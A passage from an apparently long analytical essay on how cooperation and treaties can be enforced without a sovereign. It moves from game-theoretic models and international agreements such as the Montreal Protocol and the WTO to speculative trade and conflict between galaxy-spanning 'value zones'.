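Being stronger matters less when fighting is less decisive, which Hirshleifer's model measures with a parameter, m. Suppose A has 80 per cent of all resources, B has 20 per cent, and both spend the same fraction on fighting. A's share falls to 67 per cent in the next round if m is 0.5, but rises to 94 per cent if m is 2. Wagner's model is closer to one with an infinite m, because the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Weak zones would need allies in Wagner's model, but could often defend themselves in Hirshleifer's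 if m were low enough.

Historical evidence is mixed on whether peace is more stable when power is equal or unequal. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, reports that Siverson and Tennefoss found an even distribution of power more stable, while Kim and Moul found a preponderance more stable. In Powell's own model, war is least likely when each side's share of the benefits matches what it could expect to win by force, whether or not the two sides are equal, which might explain the conflicting results. Genoa's clans faced a similar condition. Without piracy or an outside threat, two very patient clans would stay at peace only if each clan's share of the income was at least equal to its chance of winning a war.

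A party can be too strong to punish and still prefer peace. Suppose A would win a war against B 90 per cent of the time, and the war would destroy 10 of the 100 units they hold between them, leaving 90 for the winner. A could then expect to end up with 81, so if it already has 81 or more, it has no reason to attack. B can therefore keep up to 19 units, which is the 9 it could expect from fighting plus the 10 that war would destroy.

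If A has only 70, B could offer it 11 more to avoid a war. But that would strengthen A and leave B with less to fight with. If A's chance of winning rose to 95 per cent, it could expect 85.5 from a war and might demand another 4.5. Each concession could lead to a further demand, and no court or coalition could hold A to a promise to stop.

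## Treaties between states that no one can enforce

States are the closest existing example of powerful parties with no sovereign over them. If one breaks a treaty, another can take it to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force it to appear or accept the penalty. Treaties therefore have to be self-enforcing. States must also prefer joining to staying outside, because none has to sign. Getting them to join is hard when outsiders benefit too, as they do when other countries cut pollution. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) found that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share the problem.

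### How many countries stay in

In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, Barrett analyzes a simple case in which N identical countries suffer from the same pollution. Each unit of pollution removed is worth w to every country. Removing q units costs a country cq²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone stops when the next unit would cost it w, which gives q = w/c. If k countries sign a treaty and act in their joint interest, each counts the benefit to all k and removes kw/c. The outsiders still remove w/c each.

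Suppose one member leaves. Measured in units of w/c, it cuts its own effort from k to 1. The k − 1 remaining members each cut theirs from k to k − 1, because they no longer count the benefit to the one that left. Total effort falls by 2(k − 1). In units of w²/c, the leaver therefore loses 2(k − 1) in benefits and saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs. It stays if the saving is no greater than the loss:

(k² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(k − 1), which simplifies to k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0.

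The left side of the simplified condition equals (k − 1)(k − 3), so the condition holds only when k is between 1 and 3. At most three countries stay in the treaty, regardless of w, c, or the number of countries that share the problem. The FAO report gives these figures for ten countries, with w = 10 and c = 0.25.

| Members | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
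|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A member of a four-country treaty gets 5,600 but could get 6,200 by leaving while the other three kept to the treaty. A member of a three-country treaty gets 4,600 whether it stays or leaves, so that treaty just holds. It achieves about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation. If 200 countries shared the problem, a treaty of three would achieve only 0.03 per cent of that gain.

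If only two or three countries share the problem, however, all of them can join the agreement. The small number of value zones would weaken a boycott, but it would help the zones reach an agreement that includes all of them.

The limit of three countries depends on the assumptions about costs and benefits. Under other assumptions in the same report, anywhere from none to all of the countries may join, but many join only when the treaty adds little to what they would have done without it.

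### Threats that a large group would not carry out

When a country leaves the treaty in this model, the remaining members only cut their efforts a little. They could instead threaten to abandon the treaty altogether, and the folk theorem implies that this threat can keep any number of patient countries in it. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, objected that countries able to meet and talk would not carry out the threat. If one of 150 countries cheated, the other 149 would have to give up their own gains to punish it, and they would rather renegotiate.

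Barrett applied Farrell and Maskin's test for agreements that survive renegotiation. Suppose contributing costs a country C, and each contribution brings every country a benefit of B. Full cooperation among N countries then survives only if

N ≤ 1 + C/B.

With C = 4 and B = 3, only two countries can sustain full cooperation. If there were three, each would earn 5 a round from full cooperation. While an offender made amends by contributing alone, the other two would earn only 3 each, so they would forgive it immediately and the threat of punishment would not deter anyone. With C = 149 and B = 1, 150 countries can sustain full cooperation. They are willing to punish because each earns only 1 a round from full cooperation, which is no more than it earns while an offender makes amends.

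A small group of states can discourage violations by threatening to end an agreement that is worth much more to each of them than cheating. By the early twentieth century, hunters had nearly wiped out the fur seals of the North Pacific, largely by killing them at sea. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (on behalf of Canada) banned this practice. The seals bred in the United States and Russia, so the ban left the hunt to those two countries, which gave Japan and Canada a share of the pelts in return. If a member broke the ban and the four could not agree on a remedy, any of them could give notice and end the whole treaty nine months later. All four stood to lose if open hunting resumed. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* counts the treaty as a success and attributes this partly to the termination clause.

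### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, appears to contradict Barrett's theory because nearly every country has joined it. Its members may not trade with outsiders in CFCs, a major group of these chemicals, or in products that contain CFCs. They also set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying.

The trade restrictions stop producers from moving to a country outside the treaty and selling to treaty members from there. They also make staying out more expensive as membership grows. Suppose a country saves 10 by staying out but loses 1 in trade for each member. It will stay out if there are 5 members and join if there are 15. Members also have more reason to restrict trade than to carry out a threat to resume polluting, because polluting would damage the ozone layer for everyone, including themselves.

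Barrett doubted, however, that the treaty had changed much. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that taking part would bring the United States $3,575 billion in benefits and cost it $21 billion. If the United States made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still be $1,373 billion. The country had already banned CFCs in aerosols in the late 1970s. Poorer countries had less reason to act, so the fund and the trade restrictions probably mattered most to them. The protocol is good evidence that trade restrictions can bring reluctant countries into a treaty that the main powers already want, but weaker evidence that such restrictions could make a main power act against its own interests.

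### Keeping treaties that ask for little

Governments keep most of their treaties, although they rarely face formal penalties for breaking them. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes concluded that states usually break treaties because of unclear wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and that discussion and assistance work better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that high compliance may show only that treaties require little. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before because it now plays easier pieces.

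They proposed measuring a treaty's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In one example, two states would charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty, and δ is 0.95. The threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

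Much of the history of arms control fits this argument. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, reduced the number of missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was far more ambitious, and its members broke it more often. It limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American ones reached nearly 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent.

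The treaties at the end of the Cold War are harder to explain because they made deep cuts, in one case 40 per cent of long-range nuclear warheads, without providing for punishment. Downs and colleagues give these cases little weight because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons no longer existed. This is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because a change in what states wanted might explain any deep treaty that lasted without penalties.

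Their account of oil tankers compares compliance before and after a change in the rules. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but ships regularly discharged several times the limit. A new agreement then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that the water would not mix with oil. Nearly all owners complied, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about 20,000 dollars a day. Because the new rule was easier to check and also carried a heavier penalty, the case does not show which change mattered more. But it suggests that value zones would do better to limit equipment that others can inspect than conduct they cannot see.

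### Retaliation in the World Trade Organization

Trade agreements have gone further than most treaties in providing for punishment. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), either side in a dispute could veto a ruling, and the members authorized retaliation only once. The United States often acted without permission. Between 1974 and 1994, it imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it brought to the GATT. Since 1995, WTO members have had to accept a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, reject it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods.

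Downs and colleagues cite the change as evidence that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, because members agreed to it in the same negotiations that cut trade barriers. They doubt that the cuts would have been possible without the change. The WTO cannot collect payment or impose tariffs. It resembles the law merchant's court, except that only the injured country punishes the violator, so a small country's tariffs may hardly affect a large one.

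The enforcement process now has a serious gap. A country that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body, but members must appoint its seven judges by consensus. The United States has blocked new appointments, and the body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019. A group of 130 members has proposed filling the vacancies, but the US had blocked the proposal 91 times by October 2025 (Knolle, 2025, *US blocks WTO proposal to fill Appellate Body vacancies for 91st time*) and 100 times by September 2026 (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

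A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can now stop a dispute ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that has no judges. The United States did this in 2026 after a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits, which China had challenged (*Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*). Since 2020, some members have used a temporary substitute for the appeals body in disputes among themselves. Seun argues in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* that this arrangement is a better guide to the future of WTO disputes than the March 2026 ministerial conference, which gave little attention to reforming the system.

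Parts of the system still work. *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* reports that the EU won permission to retaliate against the United States in a dispute over olives. When Indonesia sought permission to retaliate against the EU, the EU objected. The EU then amended the disputed regulation in April 2026, according to its *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), though it may have planned the amendment anyway. Countries also continue to bring cases. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that Brazil asked in November 2026 for a panel to examine new American duties on its goods.

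The United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body by withholding its consent to new judges, without leaving the WTO or using force. If every value zone could veto the choice of judges, any of them could do the same. The zones could choose judges by majority vote or name replacements in advance, but the strongest zone might refuse to join on those terms.

### Information and the realist reply

The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international institutions are useful even without force because they supply information. According to the summary of his argument in Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), institutions help states see what others are doing, agree on what counts as cheating, and build reputations. They also bring the same states together regularly on many issues, so a state that cheats on one has more to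 lose.

Arms control shows how much information matters. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors because it expected them to spy. The United States and the Soviet Union made progress when they could check on each other from outside their rival's territory. Their 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which either side could detect and answer by resuming its own tests. Satellites later allowed them to count each other's missile launchers, which made the first SALT agreements possible in 1972. But the two governments got this information from their own equipment rather than from an institution, so the history supports only part of Keohane's argument.

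Information is also of little use if nobody acts on it. The United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty, and domestic politics kept it from responding firmly to those it knew of or suspected.

Realists, who hold that states with no sovereign above them must worry most about their security and power, replied that cheating is not the only obstacle to cooperation. In 1988 Joseph Grieco argued that a state may reject a deal that benefits it because the other side would gain more. Suppose a deal brings A 10 and B 20. B could spend the difference on arms and later force A to make concessions. Tit for tat would not protect A, because B might by then be strong enough to withstand A's retaliation.

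Fearon points out that this blocks a deal only if the two sides cannot divide the gains without upsetting the balance between them, for example by taking 15 each. He also found little evidence that governments in the realists' own case studies of trade between the United States, Europe and Japan feared military threats or economic extortion. The governments seemed to be bargaining for a larger share. Value zones would have more reason to fear these things, since resources might translate directly into military strength.

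### A long future makes bargaining harder

Even without such fears, the parties have to choose among many possible agreements. In Fearon's model, two states must choose between two treaties, each favoring a different state. Either treaty is better for both states than none. Each state holds out for the treaty it prefers until one gives in, and the delay hurts both. They then enforce the treaty with the grim trigger.

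Patience makes a treaty easier to enforce but also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose the better terms are worth an extra 1 a year. If a state discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, the extra is worth 10 in total. At 1 per cent it is worth 100, although the loss from another year without a treaty is unchanged.

Let r be the yearly discount rate, so that a patient state has a low r. Cooperation is worth 1 a year for the two states to divide, and D is the difference between the two treaties in what a state receives each year. Without a treaty, the states lose c₁ and c₂ a year. If neither gives in immediately, the average time until agreement is

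D / [r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)].

In Fearon's numerical example, D is 1 and both costs are 5. The average wait is one year at a discount rate of 10 per cent, ten years at 1 per cent, and 100,000 years at 0.0001 per cent.

These waits are not inevitable, because one side may concede immediately in other equilibria of the same game. The model also allows only two treaties. When the parties can instead propose any division and each knows how much the other loses by waiting, bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement. If they are unsure of each other's losses, they may still hold out to show that they can endure a delay.

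Fearon finds this pattern in the Cold War. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up the arms race indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return. In the trade talks that ended in May 1967, negotiators made their main concessions just before the American president's authority to sign a deal expired. Governments usually settle short-lived agreements, such as joint action to steady a currency, much faster. Fearon acknowledges that these cases are not a systematic test, because it is hard to measure how heavily governments discount the future.

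Value zones dividing galaxies for billions of years would have far more reason to hold out than any two governments. A patient zone might not mind the delay itself. In the numerical example, the average wait is always a tenth of 1/r, so it is the same share of the future the parties care about, however patient they are. But until they agreed on borders, the zones would have reason to arm and seize whatever they could.

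The parties might agree sooner on a temporary division, because less would depend on its terms. But they would have to bargain again when it expired, and some might have grown stronger by then. If there were at least three zones, two could threaten to settle without the third. France and Germany threatened Britain in this way when negotiating the Single European Act in the 1980s. The parties might also settle on an equal division because it is an obvious choice. In Fearon's model, an equal division is the easiest to enforce between equally powerful parties, because a party with poor terms has more reason to break the agreement.

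MacAskill suggests in the Forethought series that two countries could make a treaty permanent by building all their military and law-enforcement AI systems to uphold it and verifying each other's systems. But a permanent treaty would give each side even more reason to hold out for better terms.

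## Rare contact and slow responses

Patience makes it harder for zones to agree on terms, because each can hold out longer. But they would need a lot of patience to enforce any agreement across long distances, because two groups may deal with each other only once in a thousand years, or learn of a violation millions of years late. Rare contact and slow responses are separate problems, since two distant galaxies could exchange messages continuously even though each message would take millions of years to arrive.

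### Gaps between encounters

Suppose a zone gives each year 0.1 per cent less weight than the year before. Over a thousand years this compounds to a discount factor of about 0.37. With the standard payoffs, the grim trigger requires a factor of at least 0.5 to sustain cooperation, so two zones that met once in a thousand years would cheat each other. They could still cooperate if the gap between meetings were no longer than about 693 years.

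Larger deals would not make cooperation easier to sustain, because the gain from cheating and the value of the future trade at risk would grow by the same factor, leaving the threshold unchanged. Splitting the same trade into smaller, more frequent deals would help. If the zones held ten evenly spaced meetings per century and did a tenth of their trade at each, δ would rise to 0.90.

### When punishment arrives late

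Suppose that cheating brings a party an extra g a year until its punishment begins, L years later, and that the punishment then costs it c a year forever. At a yearly discount rate of r, the gain from cheating is worth

g(1 − e^(−rL))/r

at the moment the party decides, and the punishment costs

c × e^(−rL)/r.

Honesty pays if the cost is at least as large as the gain. Cancelling r and collecting terms gives (g + c)e^(−rL) ≥ g, which simplifies to

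e^(rL) ≤ 1 + c/g.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a cheater gains 2 per round and later loses 2 per round, so c equals g and the condition is that e^(−rL) be at least 0.5. This is the same threshold as for the grim trigger, with the lag replacing the gap between meetings. The table gives the longest lag at which cheating still brings no net gain.

| Yearly discount rate | c = g | c = 10g | c = 100g |
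|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 693 years | 2,400 years | 4,600 years |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 years | 2.4 million years | 4.6 million years |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million years | 24 million years | 46 million years |

Harsher punishment does little to extend the longest lag that still deters cheating, because that lag grows only with the logarithm of c/g. If r is 0.1 per cent a year, a punishment sent at the speed of light from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take about 2.5 million years to arrive and would deter cheating only if c/g were a number with more than a thousand digits. Lowering r works much better, since a rate ten times lower allows a lag ten times as long.

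Laboratory subjects also cooperate more when they can respond faster. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds while their payoffs accumulated. When players could change their moves at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent in most cases. It was less than half that when the minute was divided into eight periods, and close to zero when players moved only once. With one-second periods, cooperation was nearly as high as in continuous play.

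### How patient a zone would have to be

If c equals g and the lag is 2.5 million years, the discount rate r must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or one in 3.6 million. No investor uses a rate that low, but a group that cares equally about people in every century has no reason to discount the future merely because it is later.

Such a group would still have to allow for the chance that the relationship ends. Avinash Dixit's *Economic Governance 2* (2007) includes both the players' impatience and their chances of survival in the effective discount rate. For a zone with no impatience, the condition with c equal to g means that the relationship must have at least an even chance of still existing when the punishment arrives. Conquest, collapse or a change of values on either side could end it, as could an invention that made the trade worthless. If the two zones were equally fragile, each could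 contribute a risk of at most about one in 7 million a year.

No human institution has lasted nearly this long. The villagers of Törbel founded their association in 1483, and the time since then is less than a four-thousandth of the lag to Andromeda. MacAskill describes a zone run by an AI that enforces a fixed constitution and keeps many copies of itself. Such a zone might last long enough, but nobody can yet estimate its yearly risk of failure to within a factor of a thousand.

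This uncertainty favours honesty. Suppose a zone with no impatience thinks that relationships of this kind probably end at a rate of one in 100,000 a year, but gives a 5 per cent chance to a rate of one in 10 million. The average of the two rates is about 34 times the limit. Yet if c equals g, the zone can expect to gain about 206,000 years' worth of g by cheating and to lose about 389,000. Nearly all of the loss comes from the unlikely case in which the relationship is durable, because the zone has a long future to lose only in that case. A zone that saw even a small chance of a very durable relationship could therefore meet the bound, provided it did not discount the future for any other reason.

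### A trade with Andromeda

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the example of a trade between Earl, who lives on Earth, and Andy, who lives in the Andromeda galaxy. Andy values "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, so Earl agrees to spend some of his resources on it. In return, Andy agrees to run copies of Earl on his computers.

If Andy cheats, Forethought estimates that Earl learns of it about 2 million years later. Earl can then stop making hedonium, but Andy has already had 2 million years of it without giving anything in return. News that Andy cheated may take even longer to reach his other trading partners. Forethought concludes that governing galaxies by spotting offences from afar and punishing them afterwards "is doomed to failure", and that justice has to be local. A footnote to *A nightwatchman on every probe* credits Kevin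 Kohler with observing that past empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. The delay from Andromeda is about ten million times as long.

Forethought's conclusion is too strong for very patient traders. Andy's 2 million free years are a large gain, but he may have billions of years of trade to lose. Empires are also a harder case than trade, because an emperor has to direct distant officials, while Earl only has to decide whether to keep his side of the deal.

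The length of the lag depends on what Andy wants. If he cares that hedonium exists, whether or not he ever sees it, he begins to lose as soon as Earl stops making it, which happens after one light journey, or 2.5 million years. If he wants something Earl sends him, such as new discoveries, shipments already on the way keep arriving for another 2.5 million years after Earl stops. The lag is then a full round trip, and the limit on r falls by half, to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. Clearing up a misunderstanding also takes a round trip. If Earl wrongly accuses Andy, Andy's denial reaches Earl 5 million years after Earl sent the accusation.

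Verification may be harder than waiting. Forethought notes that, from a distance, a computer running hedonium probably looks the same as one running copies of Earl. Earl might be able to measure the heat from Andy's machines, but he could not determine from this what they compute. Andy could also run the copies only long enough to record their lives, then send the recordings.

Patience can make up for slow detection. Suppose evidence of cheating turns up at random, with a chance of q each year, and then takes L years to have any effect. The condition becomes

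e^(rL) × (1 + r/q) ≤ 1 + c/g.

If c equals g, the lag is 2.5 million years and r is one in 10 million, Andy does better by staying honest as long as Earl detects cheating within 5.6 million years on average. But if Earl can never find out what Andy's computers run, q is zero and Andy won't stay honest, however patient he is.

### How honesty declines with distance

Most trading networks lie between a village, where everyone hears everything, and two galaxies, where contact is rare and slow. *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (Dixit 2003) models traders who live around a circle and trade twice, each time with a random partner. The chance of meeting someone at distance x is proportional to e^(−αx), so most partners are near neighbours. If a trader cheats, someone who lives at distance y from the victim hears of it with probability e^(−βy). A cheater whose second partner has heard of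 the offence gets a worse deal. The gain from honest trade is proportional to e^(θx), rising with distance because distant partners offer more unusual goods.

In Dixit's model, traders are spread around a circle, and honesty is self-enforcing only between those who live close enough together. If the circle is small, everyone deals honestly. Past a critical size, adding people usually shrinks the distance over which honesty holds, so the newcomers can damage trade that used to work. Suppose a trader on a circle of the critical size is just willing to deal honestly with the person on the opposite side. If more people settle on that side, news of cheating there is less likely to reach all of them, which makes cheating safer. The risk of losing the newcomers as trading partners also discourages cheating, but in Dixit's calculations the first effect is larger for plausible values.

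Suppose that honesty can hold everywhere without courts only if the farthest trader is no more than distance 2 away. With α at 1 and θ at 0.5, his formula for the gains from honest trade gives 1.46 per trader in a world of exactly that size. In an enormous world where honesty reached only to distance 1, the gain would be 0.79. Courts that enforced honesty everywhere would raise the gain in the enormous world to 2, but if they cost 0.7 per trader, the net gain would be 1.3, less than in the small world without courts. Worlds of intermediate size do worst, because they are too large for honesty to hold everywhere without courts and too small to justify the expense of courts.

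In Dixit's model, distant traders may never hear that someone cheated, whereas between galaxies the news arrives late. The two obstacles have the same mathematical form, since a delay of y years multiplies a future loss by e^(−ry), where r is the annual discount rate. At a rate of one in 10 million, a loss that begins after 2.5 million years still counts for 78 per cent of an immediate one, but at 0.1 per cent it counts for almost nothing. For very patient zones, enforcement could therefore work as it does in a small world.

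Distance in the model can also be social, and people can reduce social distance. *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* models people who send signals before they trade to show that they are closer to their partners than they seem. Its example is trade between groups in precolonial Africa. Such signals can support trade among large and varied populations, where group punishment breaks down. A zone might similarly publish the design of the AI that governs it, or adopt a common standard of conduct that puts it at some disadvantage. This could persuade others that the zone meant to keep its word, but it would not help them learn any sooner if the zone broke it.

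### The end of contact

Space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and if the expansion keeps accelerating, light will eventually be unable to cross it. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that this will happen between our galaxy group and its nearest neighbours in about 150 billion years. Gravity holds our galaxy together with the other 54 galaxies in the Local Group, including Andromeda, so Earl and Andy would not lose contact in this way. Zones in different groups would eventually lose contact, and they could foresee this.

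Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, counted how many messages could pass back and forth before then. A light signal that leaves today can never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16.6 billion light years away. Olson treats this distance as a budget. Settlers who travel at a fraction v of the speed of light to a galaxy R billion light years away use up R/v of the budget, and each later message uses R. The number of messages is therefore

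n = 16.6/R − 1/v.

Settlers who travelled at half the speed of light to a colony 2 billion light years away could exchange six messages with home, enough for three questions and their answers. Nearer colonies could exchange many more.

| Destination | Distance in light years | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group | 6 million | 2,770 |
| IC 342 group, the nearest separate group | 11 million | 1,510 |
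| Perseus–Pisces supercluster | 230 million | 70 |

If settlers spread from Earth at nearly the speed of light, seven eighths of the volume they eventually occupied would be too far away for even one message to reach Earth. People on Earth could never learn whether the colonists there had kept a promise, and so could never punish them for breaking one.

If zones can talk only for a limited time, their last exchange is a final round, and in theory cooperation unravels backward from it. This seems too pessimistic when there are many rounds. Friedman and Oprea's subjects also knew when their game would end, but they cooperated at high rates when the one-minute game was divided into 60 periods. Contact with Perseus–Pisces would allow about as many messages, and contact with NGC 300 far more. The comparison is loose, because the subjects saw each other's moves perfectly and had little at stake,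 while a zone might plan its final betrayal for billions of years.

The date of the end is also uncertain. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), an event horizon, the boundary beyond which signals sent now will never reach us, exists only if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating and becomes at least exponential. The standard cosmological model predicts this, but Ord notes some evidence against the model. Doubt about the date may keep cooperation from unravelling for now, but zones with billions of years to measure the expansion could remove most of that doubt.

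Promises meant to last beyond the end of contact are the more serious difficulty. A zone in NGC 300 might promise to set aside some of its stars for another zone's purposes forever. Once contact had ended, nobody outside could check whether it was keeping the promise, and most of the zone's history might still lie ahead. Borders would be less of a concern, because a zone that no message can reach is also safe from invasion.

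### Securing a deal in advance

Zones could try to secure a deal before they had any reason to distrust each other. Each could, for example, leave something valuable with the other as a deposit or hostage. Andy might own a few stars in the Milky Way, and Earl could seize them if Andy cheated. Andy would then have something to lose even if his own galaxy supplied everything he needed. The lag would remain, however, since Earl could seize the stars only after hearing that Andy had cheated. At a discount rate of one in 10 million, the threat alone would keep Andy honest if the stars were worth at least 28 per cent of g to him each year.

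Earl might also seize the stars without cause, and Andy would not find out for 2.5 million years. A safer hostage is something its owner values but the holder has no use for, such as an archive of the owner's early history.

A neutral party could hold the deposits instead, as in the refundable scheme of Salizzoni and colleagues, who suggest that states might pledge government bonds this way under trade or climate agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's total deposit must be at least as large as the gain from cheating in the last round, no matter how patient the players are or how long the game lasts. The holder must also be able to see what the players do. If the deposit backed a promise to be kept after contact ended, the holder would have to stay in the debtor's region and remain neutral there, with no one outside to check on it.

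Inspectors stationed near the debtor could reveal cheating. In *Two-Tier Market Institutions* (Dixit, 2004), the cost of monitoring a trade rises in proportion to its distance from the monitor. Splitting a market into ten districts, each with a monitor at its centre, therefore cuts the total monitoring cost by nine tenths, not counting the cost of passing news between districts. The diamond trade works this way, with about twenty exchanges around the world. If a dealer refuses to pay a judgment at one exchange, all the others soon display his name and photograph.

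Inspectors in Andromeda could also warn other zones sooner than Earl could. Suppose a third zone lies 2.5 million light years beyond Andromeda. A complaint from Earl would reach it 7.5 million years after the offence, because the news would first have to travel to Earth and then back past Andromeda. A direct message from the inspectors would take 2.5 million years. But Earl would have to trust inspectors whom he could not replace or question for millions of years, during which Andy could try to bribe or alter them. Forethought would go further and give a resident AI the power to stop violations on the spot.

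Simultaneous trade avoids most of these problems. Milgrom and colleagues note that barter on the spot is almost the only kind of exchange that leaves no room for cheating. Earl and Andy cannot trade on the spot once they live in different galaxies, but they could before Andy leaves. Earl could give Andy some stars in the Milky Way in exchange for the right to send his own settlers to part of Andromeda. Each would look after what he valued in both galaxies, without relying on the other to keep a promise from far away.

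The swap would give them new borders with each other to defend, but they could respond to each other much faster. If their nearest stars were 5 light years apart and a violation took 5 years to have consequences, honesty would be the better strategy at discount rates of up to 14 per cent a year when c equals g, so ordinary human patience would be enough.

### Fewer quarrels and older news

Zones that kept their distance would have fewer disputes. If one encounter in a hundred leads to a dispute, two zones that meet once a year will have about 10,000 disputes in a million years, while two that meet once in a thousand years will have about 10. Distant zones also share few resources, and most of what one does at home cannot harm the other. They might need little agreement beyond a promise to stay out of each other's territory.

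Each of those ten disputes would be harder to settle, though, because the zones would have little experience of each other and each reply might take millions of years. They would also have to judge each other on old evidence. A zone in the Milky Way would see what Andromeda's inhabitants were building 2.5 million years ago. It could not tell whether a fleet had set out since, and a fleet travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about 25,000 years after its departure became visible. Hobbes's distrust does not require frequent contact, because a zone may arm against what its neighbour could have done since then without being seen.

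## Whether conquest across space would pay

A zone that cannot see what its neighbour has sent could still feel safe if the neighbour would lose more from any attack than it could win. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 why such an advantage for defence favours peace. States with no sovereign above them face a security dilemma, in which whatever one state does to protect itself makes the others less safe, so they arm in response. When defence has the advantage, a state can make itself much safer while making its neighbours only slightly less so, and states that want no more territory can all be secure at once.

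Jervis treated how hard it is to attack separately from the advantage of striking first. Even where conquest is difficult, a war can start if each side believes that striking first will decide it. European governments in 1914 expected quick victories for whoever attacked, but trenches and machine guns gave the defenders an overwhelming advantage. If the governments had known this, Jervis argued, they would have manned their own trenches, which would have threatened nobody.

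### How much defence is enough

Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Critics object that nobody can measure this ratio reliably even for existing armies, so any figure for a war between galaxies is a guess.

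Call the ratio R. Suppose a zone holds resources worth G and spends a share s of them on defence. An attacker must then spend RsG to take territory worth at most G, so the attack does not pay if

s ≥ 1/R.

If R is 10, the zone needs to spend 10 per cent of its resources on defence. If R is 1,000, it needs only 0.1 per cent. The attacker's size does not appear in the condition, so a small zone could be safe beside an enormous one. If R were 1,000 and the Milky Way spent 1 per cent of its resources on defence, total utilitarians who held all the other accessible galaxies would have to spend ten galaxies' worth of resources to win one. They could easily afford this, but they would end up with less than they had before. (In Hirshleifer's model, this kind of safety corresponds to a low decisiveness of fighting.)

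However, R depends on how much territory the attacker tries to take and on which country is attacking. The Course Correct, a blog on the risks of new technologies, gives the example of a mountainous country with a small population. Taking half of it might cost an attacker three times what the defence costs, but taking all of it might cost no more than the defence, because the defenders cannot cover the whole territory.

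### Three weapons between two galaxies

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025) considers a hypothetical war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Millidge assumes that each galaxy belongs to one civilization, which has invented everything it ever will and can use the energy of all its stars. The two civilizations are assumed to be about equally strong, and nothing can travel faster than light. Millidge, an AI researcher who admits to not being a physicist, concludes that defence has a fairly strong advantage.

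Lasers are the most powerful weapon in this analysis. A Dyson sphere around each star, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of the star's light, could power a laser. If all the lasers in a galaxy fired together, they could deliver 10³⁵ watts to a spot a few hundred kilometres wide. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, which the lasers would deliver in about a thousandth of a second. (Millidge says ten millionths of a second, which does not match these figures.) The target would get no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beam.

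The laser would have to be much larger than the thousands of kilometres Millidge suggests. Millidge estimates that a telescope array able to make out something one kilometre wide in Andromeda would be about 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The same optics apply to a laser beam, so hitting a spot 300 kilometres wide would take an array about 50 million kilometres across. A civilization that had surrounded every star with collectors could presumably build an array that size.

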